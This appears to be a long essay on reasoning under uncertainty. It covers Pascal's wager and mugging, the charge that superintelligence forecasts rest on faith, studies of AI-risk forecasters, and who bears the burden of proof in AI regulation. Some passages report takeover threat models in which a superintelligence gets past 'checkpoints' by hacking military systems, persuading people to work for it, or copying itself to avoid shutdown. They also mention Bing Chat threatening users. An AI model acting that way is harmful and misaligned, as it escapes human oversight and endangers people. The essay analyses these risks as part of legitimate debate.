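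In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel considers how a rule that calls for precautions against catastrophes applies to climate change. Climate change counts as a catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel says is not a catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax and doesn't forbid it. The reviewer objects that nobody has said what makes an economic loss a catastrophe, or how to compare one with a catastrophe for health. He also worries that the same harm will be counted twice if scientists lean towards caution in their findings and regulators then lean towards caution in using them.

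Steel's reply saves the principle from forbidding everything. But if a ban and the thing it bans could both kill thousands of people, and the evidence for each danger is equally good, his rule recommends neither, and people still have to compare the harms. Suppose another year of trials would lead to 1,000 deaths if a new heart drug is safe, but prevent a net 5,000 deaths if it has a hidden fault. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. For a hay fever pill with the same possible fault, a year's delay might be only as bad as 5 deaths, and the threshold would be about 0.1%. It is reasonable to make the manufacturer prove that the pill is very safe, but applying the same standard to the heart drug could kill more people than it saved.

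### Pascal's wager

The threshold falls as b rises, and if b is infinite it falls to zero. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used this in an argument for religious faith. A believer gives up only finite things, such as some pleasures and time spent in worship. If God exists and rewards faith with eternal happiness, the gain is infinite. Any probability above zero that this is true then seems enough to justify living as a believer.

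Small probabilities can justify action even when no payoff is infinite. Jeffrey finds an argument of the same form in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge that we may never find. If finding knowledge has a value of 1,000 and a wasted search has a value of −1, it is rational to look even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand. Jeffrey adds that the faith in these arguments is a commitment to a course of action, not a conviction that a claim is true. So even if the wager worked, it would be a reason to live as a believer, not evidence that God exists.

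The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. A god might save only Muslims, or only people who worship Zeus. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Pigliucci and Boudry similarly suggest that God might congratulate sceptics on their critical thinking. If each of these gods has a nonzero probability and offers an infinite reward, every way of life has an infinite expected value, so we can't rank them by expected value.

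A defender could answer that when the prizes are equal, people should choose the one they are most likely to win. This is sensible, and a Christian may well think the Christian God much more probable than Professor God. But the Christian now needs an argument about which god is more probable, and the wager was supposed to make that kind of argument unnecessary.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's post describes a finite problem that is harder to escape. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him five dollars. The number he names is easy to write in a special notation, but it has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but however small its probability, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh it. Yudkowsky was worried that an AI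 that strictly followed such calculations would take seriously a threat that a person would laugh at.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version with gains instead of threats. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

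The many-gods objection doesn't work as well here. The stranger might instead kill all those people only if he gets the five dollars, but this possibility cancels out his threat only if the two are exactly equally likely. Even a slight difference in probability, multiplied by the number of victims, makes an enormous difference in expected deaths.

One remedy is to make a claim less probable the more is at stake. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability that any given person can decide the fate of N people roughly in proportion to N. The expected number of deaths then stops growing with the number of people threatened. But according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*,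 Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could apply even to claims that are probable enough to take seriously. For a large enough N, it would outweigh any evidence a person could ever see, even if the stranger split the sky open to prove his powers. Yudkowsky also considered penalising theories that would take a huge amount of computation to simulate, but noticed that this would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

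The other remedy is to cap how much any outcome can matter, or to treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. For example, someone who is certain to live for one more happy year could swap this for a 99% chance of ten years, then swap that for a chance 99% as large of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 1,000 of them the person has only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving the day.

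A "reckless" theory recommends every swap, and so recommends paying the mugger. A "timid" theory rejects a swap at some point, even if the prize would grow a trillionfold instead of tenfold and the added risk is tiny. The remaining option is what Beckstead and Thomas call a "non-transitive" theory, on which each swap is an improvement but the last gamble is no better than the first year.

A ceiling on value makes a theory timid. Rounding small probabilities down to zero creates a further problem. Suppose an airline ignores any risk below one in a million, and skipping a certain check adds one in ten million to the chance that a flight will crash. The airline would skip the check every time, and over ten million flights the skipped checks would have a 63% chance of causing at least one crash.

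People don't need to solve this problem to decide whether to get out of bed for a smoke alarm. The family can estimate the chance of a fire by counting past alarms, but Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion. The threshold is much more useful when people have some evidence for the probability they use.

### Clifford and James

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote in 1877 that it is morally "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence" (quoted in Irwin, Dagnall and Drinkwater, *The Ethics of Belief in Paranormal Phenomena*, 2022). His example was a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs but talks himself out of his doubts. He sends the ship to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford says the shipowner would have been just as guilty if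 the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

The American psychologist and philosopher William James replied to Clifford in an essay republished in 1897. He thought people had two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cared only about avoiding errors. Someone who suspends judgment can't be wrong, but may miss an important truth. James therefore allowed people to believe without sufficient evidence if the evidence can't settle the question, the choice matters greatly, and putting it off amounts to choosing one side. He thought religious belief could meet these conditions.

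The distinction between acting and believing weakens both arguments. The shipowner would have been wrong to send the ship out even if he had honestly and correctly believed that it was 95% likely to arrive, because a 5% chance of drowning everyone aboard is far too high. Many of the choices James had in mind require only action. A walker lost in the mountains can take the more promising path without believing that it leads home.

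James has a stronger case when holding a belief can help make it true. In one of his examples, a man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will be warmer company, and so is more likely to be liked, than one who waits for proof. This benefit gives him a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the acquaintance likes him already. Philosophers also still disagree about whether people can choose what to believe, as Irwin and colleagues note. The man can be friendly without settling whether he is liked or whether he can choose to believe it, and he will soon have better evidence of the acquaintance's feelings.

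## Should predictions of superintelligence be judged like religious claims?

William James thought that some beliefs that go beyond the evidence are reasonable. A fideist goes further and believes on faith, without proof or adequate evidence. Most arguments about fideism concern religion, but in 2012 Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello applied the word to people who expect superintelligence, an AI system far better than any human at almost all mental tasks.

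They were criticising belief in an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. If a machine can improve its own intelligence, each improvement should make it better at the next, and after enough rounds it might become far more intelligent than people. Many who expect this call it the Singularity.

### The charge of faith

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligence explosion would be weighty, nobody has seen one, and it is remote in time.
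2. A belief about such an event needs either a proof from premises that are at least nearly certain, or adequate evidence from experience.
3. People who believe in the explosion have neither.
4. So they believe in it on faith.

The main comparison is with the miracles in the Christian creeds, which are also weighty, unseen and distant in time. The conclusion is only about the believers, so it would stand even if an intelligence explosion happened next year. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello doubt that anyone should take fideism seriously in engineering, and add that orthodox Christians such as Descartes and Leibniz thought it was wishful thinking even in religion.

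To support the third premise, they examine the philosopher David Chalmers's argument, which assumes that AI will eventually reach human level unless something prevents it. They reply that human minds might be more powerful than any standard computer, in which case AI running on standard computers could never match them. This reply works as long as nobody can be certain that minds aren't like this. They also object that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence.

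This shows there is no proof, but a person can have reasons for a belief without being certain of it. Suppose someone gives AI a 90% chance of reaching human level, an 80% chance of then passing it, and a 70% chance of then going far beyond it. The chance of all three is about 50%. These numbers are partly guesses, but this person isn't relying on faith if they have some evidence for each number and would revise it in response to more. The charge of relying on faith is fairer against someone who is sure the explosion is coming.

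Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, published a reply alongside the argument. He wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Experiments would be better, but they can rarely settle what engineers will achieve, so people have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He suggested one definition of superhuman intelligence, which was a machine that passes Turing's test by conversing as well as a person and then runs much faster. He also accepted some faith, because he thought that without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but the world would lose many inventions.

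Michael Anissimov, another defender of the Singularity, attacked the suggestion that minds do more than computers can. He said that few cognitive scientists believe this, and compared it to older ideas about human uniqueness that science has abandoned, such as that people are separate from the animal kingdom. That is a good reason to think the suggestion improbable, but it doesn't make Chalmers's assumption certain, and Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello had denied only that it was certain.

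They had also proposed their own milestone, which was for a computer to write a program for a simple function given in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought the software of 2012 might already manage this. By late 2026 it is routine. A chatbot can take seconds to write a program that adds up the squares of all the primes below n, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This isn't strong evidence for an explosion, since someone who expected AI to stall later would also have predicted it. But anyone who thought the milestone was a serious obstacle should now consider an explosion more likely than they did before.

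### Does it matter where the idea came from?

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) argues that popular books about superintelligence borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. It focuses on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The parallels are close, even though nearly all such authors reject the biblical God.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
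|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit the mind and then die |
| What will end it | God, soon | Advancing technology, soon |
| What people will become | Angelic beings in a new kingdom | Minds copied into machines |
| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |
| Why it must happen | It is God's plan | Progress is inevitable |

Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to be sacred. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. He concludes that a culture's religion affects how it receives machines. Two cultures are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides religion, but the parallels in the table are hard to attribute to chance.

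He doesn't say the predictions are therefore false, and that wouldn't follow. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

The origin of a belief can still make its popularity nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that people who grew up with apocalyptic stories would be 70% likely to predict a machine paradise if one were coming, and 60% likely if it weren't. Their prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it would barely change the probability of the paradise. A larger change would require other evidence, such as measurements of what AI can do.

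Evidence may support some predictions about superintelligence and not others. Faster progress in AI makes it more likely that machines will outthink people, but gives much less support to the idea that computers will bring back the dead. A person can accept the first prediction and think the second is taken from the Bible.

### Mechanisms and dates

Predictions of superintelligence and religious prophecies should meet the same standard, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the subject, but the evidence for them may be very different. People who expect an intelligence explosion propose a mechanism: AI does AI research and so produces better AI. Researchers can test parts of this, for example by measuring how much AI speeds up their own work. The mechanism might fail if discoveries become harder to make as quickly as AI gets better at making them, but people can measure that too. Someone who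 expects God to end the world usually has no mechanism to test.

Many people who predict superintelligence give dates, so their predictions could be shown wrong. Doomsday cults give dates too, and some of the dates for superintelligence have already passed. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a coordinated effort could bring the Singularity by about 2016. It didn't come, but he can say that nobody made the effort, so the missed date is weak evidence against him. Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will match human mental abilities by 2029 has no such condition.

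Doomsday cults often choose a later date when a prediction fails, whereas AI forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* follows predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is as capable as people at most mental tasks. Forecasters tended to bring their dates forward in 2023 and 2024 and push them back in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 brought it forward. It adds that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next change. If a forecaster always says that AGI is ten years away, they should notice the pattern and choose a much later date now.

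High stakes can discourage doubt about both religious claims and predictions of superintelligence. A Christian may be afraid to question hell, and someone who questions whether AI could kill everyone may seem reckless. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares the case for treating extinction by AI as a global priority to Pascal's wager. It argues that if AI researchers really accepted such reasoning, they would want to stop all AI research immediately, and most don't.

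This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging. It doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, since people take precautions against far smaller risks. Researchers may also keep working because they expect their rivals to carry on without them. Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is very unlikely, and their case depends much more on that judgment than on the comparison with Pascal.

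### Which side is making the extraordinary claim?

In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared people who fear an AI catastrophe to an apocalypse cult. He complained that they have no testable hypothesis and fall back on saying that nobody can prove it won't happen. He is right that a failure to disprove the catastrophe is no evidence for it, as with Russell's teapot, but many of the people he criticizes give other arguments.

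In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) criticises effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of them believe that humanity now faces a very high existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. Many also expect AI to improve extremely fast. Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary in Sagan's sense, and says that showing they are physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards them, isn't enough.

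Thorstad's detailed examples are about subjects other than AI. The economist Robin Hanson, well known among effective altruists, thinks there have been at least a thousand dramatic UFO sightings with strong evidence behind them. He gives substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, are responsible for some of them. Thorstad objects that Hanson hardly argues against the usual explanation, that the observers were mistaken. He also criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky for claiming, largely on the strength of economics blogs, that bad monetary policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars. Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky relied on, thought the figure excessive. These examples give good reason to check such people's arguments carefully, but they don't show how strong the evidence about AI is.

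One reply is that the fear of AI isn't extraordinary at all. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a blog post, derives it from five premises that the author finds hard to deny:

- AI keeps getting better and never gets worse.
- More intelligence always helps.
- Nobody knows how to make AI share human values.
- Resources are finite, so AI will compete with people for them.
- People can't stop an AI that is more intelligent than they are.

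One commenter answered that everybody thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever make an extraordinary claim. The commenter also pointed out that AI could keep improving without soon passing humans, and that the fourth premise assumes something about what AI will want. Another argued that companies can sell an AI only if it does roughly what its users ask, so control over AI may improve along with its ability.

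The number of premises matters too. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. People could therefore find every premise quite plausible and still think the conclusion improbable, though both figures are far higher than one in a million.

However, people can do the same multiplication for survival. Sceptics tend to list the things that would all have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while people who are more worried list what would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one of the lists must include unnecessary steps or treat steps as less likely than they are.

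### Technologies or species?

The starting probability depends heavily on the reference class, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose there were 100 major technologies before AI, and none wiped out humanity. By Laplace's rule, the chance that AI will is 1/102, or about 1%. Now suppose AI will be to people as people were to other large mammals, and 6 of 10 comparable species died out after humans arrived. The rule then gives 7/12, or about 58%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the first probability to only 9% and the second to 93%.

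Neither class fits well. Earlier technologies had no goals and couldn't make plans, while mammoths didn't design humans or decide how to train them. The record of technologies is also somewhat like the catch from Eddington's net, because nobody would be here to record a technology that had killed everybody.

Richards and colleagues reject the comparison with species. Apart from humans, they know of no species that wiped out a less intelligent one. They also point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped destroy three-quarters of all species. This shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that intelligence helps, and the human case is the one that worries people.

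Their better argument is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. They think a superintelligence would see this and want to preserve us. This dependence makes the case different from that of humans and mammoths. But it protects people only while it lasts, and many companies would like to automate the work AI now needs people to do.

### Looking for warning signs

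Richards and colleagues also argue that there would be "checkpoints" before human extinction. To do without people, an AI would need a fully automated economy, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. People would see these developments coming and could intervene. Since no such economy exists, they conclude that the danger isn't pressing.

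The missing signs are good evidence against an imminent catastrophe of this kind but very weak evidence against a distant one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI able to kill everyone next year would already have an automated economy supporting it. Seeing no such economy then divides the odds of a catastrophe next year by about 20. But if a catastrophe were coming in 2070, there might be only a 5% chance of seeing the automated economy today, so its absence lowers the odds of a catastrophe in 2070 by only about 5%.

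In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) object that a superintelligence might get past the checkpoints unseen. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to work for it, or hack into military systems instead of waiting to be given access. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, so nobody could simply switch it off.

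If so, the lack of signs would be weaker evidence. But like the claim that aliens erase every trace of their visits, this reply needs independent support, such as tests in which existing systems deceive their users.

Swoboda and colleagues think the best opportunity to intervene comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building a malevolent doomsday computer. That would require developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and all refrain from building it, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt they would do either. Models' new abilities have surprised their developers, and when an open letter in 2023 asked companies to pause for six months, none of the leading ones did.

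### Twenty-two people who couldn't agree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Staff at the study's funder and other effective altruists had recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the field. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts.

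The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but half of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 832, so the median sceptic would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's median.

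Both groups accepted Sagan's maxim but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. They used different reference classes, and both groups knew that reference classes can mislead.

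The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This is evidence against the idea that only people with a quasi-religious longing expect such machines. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

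The participants also looked for events before 2031 that would bring their views closer together. The best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance of this and would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance of it and would lower the probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. The concerned group therefore treated the absence of a warning sign as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.89. Learning whether evaluators had reached this conclusion would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

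Each group also trusted its own experts most. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Like ufologists and astronomers, the two groups couldn't agree on who the relevant experts were. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how divided experts are in general. But the study shows that intelligent people can spend weeks on the same arguments and summarise each other's views well, yet barely change their own.

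### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger set of arguments. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between 2018 and March 2026 about AI's risks and effects. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find where the reasoning conflicted. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

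| Subject of the premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the rest. The speakers discussed current facts more than anything else but disagreed relatively little about them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts.

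The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the dangers of AI are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could help people recover from a disaster.

This is some evidence against treating the debate as a conflict between religious beliefs, though people can hold beliefs about causes on faith too. The sample comes from only one podcast, whose guests mostly talk about science and technology. The speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements.

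Koçak and colleagues hope that research can narrow disputes about causes and that forecasts will change as evidence comes in. This hope is realistic for questions about the speed of progress, but it is harder to see how anyone could safely test whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

### How the forecasts have done

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including some short-term questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics.

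On these four questions, the experts gave the actual results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the true ratio is much lower, because the questions weren't independent: faster AI progress overall would make all four results more likely.

Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI test scores in earlier forecasts, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

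These failures are a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect a catastrophe, since AI could improve quickly and remain under control. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't underestimate every technology.

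By 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. As of December 2026, the best models often finish tasks that long, so even the 2028 forecast may prove too late.

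Other forecasters have chosen milestones that don't need a standardised test. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its authors moved their dates slightly earlier than in their last forecast.

Some people have changed their minds by much more. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

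Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Suppose somebody else gives that explosion a 60% chance over the same period. If it happens, the result will favour that person's view over Erdil's by 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour Erdil's by 2 to 1.

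## Who should have to prove what before governments act on AI risk?

Governments have to set AI policy before anyone knows whether Erdil's forecast was right. Many of the arguments about how they should do this are over which of two rules to follow. One is to regulate an AI system only once someone has shown that it does harm, and the other is to permit it only once someone has shown that it is safe. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear. When experts can't rule out a disaster but can't show that one is likely either, only the first rule lets the developer go ahead.

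Waiting for proof of harm makes sense if people can repair the early damage and a needless restriction would be costly or hard to repeal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). That may be a fair trade for harms such as fraud, but after human extinction nobody would be left to improve the rules.

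Waiting for proof of safety makes sense if the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the evidence for a claim of safety should get stronger as the possible failures get worse and harder to reverse. Designers of commercial aircraft, for comparison, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone couldn't show this, because testers would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of flying, to be 95% sure. But engineers can also reason from the known failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail in one hour out of a thousand, all three will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

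Navaie accepts that AI researchers have no such failure rates, and that no finite set of tests could show that a general-purpose AI is safe in every situation. A government that required this proof would in effect ban the technology.

### Evidence before regulation

In September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, seventeen researchers set out a version of the first rule. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.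 If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information found in any library, restricting the chatbot won't prevent many poisonings.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to do more than wait. They called for more openness from developers, suggested a registry of capable models, and proposed an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real harm. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible developments with policy responses in advance. People who disagree about the odds could still agree on such a plan. For example, someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance by 2029 and someone who gives it 60% could both promise to support restrictions if evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

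### Can anyone put a number on catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that extinction by AI has no good reference class, unlike car accidents, which insurers can count. Forecasters can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of progress in AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

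A forecaster could instead point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by no more than one percentage point.

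Let ε be the second forecaster's minimum, here 0.01. One common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, the first forecaster's average lead is roughly ε². The effect of luck on an average over N questions shrinks as 1/√N, so it falls below ε² only when N exceeds roughly 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under another common rule, the Brier score, this would take about a trillion questions.

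These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and somewhat more than 100,000 questions would be enough. Checking only the unlikely events would take even fewer. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, we should suspect exaggeration, because accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. So a forecaster's record can reveal exaggeration about rare events in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still deny that it shows anything about AI.

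They also make a political argument. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and it shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric, and that people who want restrictions must defend their probabilities. This is a presumption like Whately's, which can hold whether or not the opponents of restrictions are probably right. But someone who fears an AI disaster could answer that letting companies take the risk also imposes it on people who reasonably object.

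Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that claim needs as much support as the claim that restrictions would reduce it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because people can check later whose forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, but not for extinction.

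Even unreliable estimates can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a restriction would do 1 unit of harm if the danger were not real and prevent 49 units if it were. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 2%, which is well within the experts' range, so the decision depends on which expert is right. For a milder measure with a ratio of 1 to 999, the threshold is 0.1%, and even an expert who put the probability at 0.25% should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

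### Who controls the evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. AI companies hold much of the information and decide what to release. In 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the mistake.

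A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. But if every flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The letter's signatories objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of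 mass casualties from advanced models. Like other uses of "no evidence", this left unclear whether anyone had looked for the danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the bill.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A later version of the article stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

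This history is a good reason to distrust an industry's assurances but a weak reason to think that AI is dangerous. A company would probably ask for more evidence whether or not its product was harmful. The danger also turned out to be real in all of these examples, and a fair comparison would include false alarms. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that, unlike in those cases, some heads of AI companies themselves talk about the dangers. On a cynical reading, they do so to persuade governments that only their companies can manage the risk.

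### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

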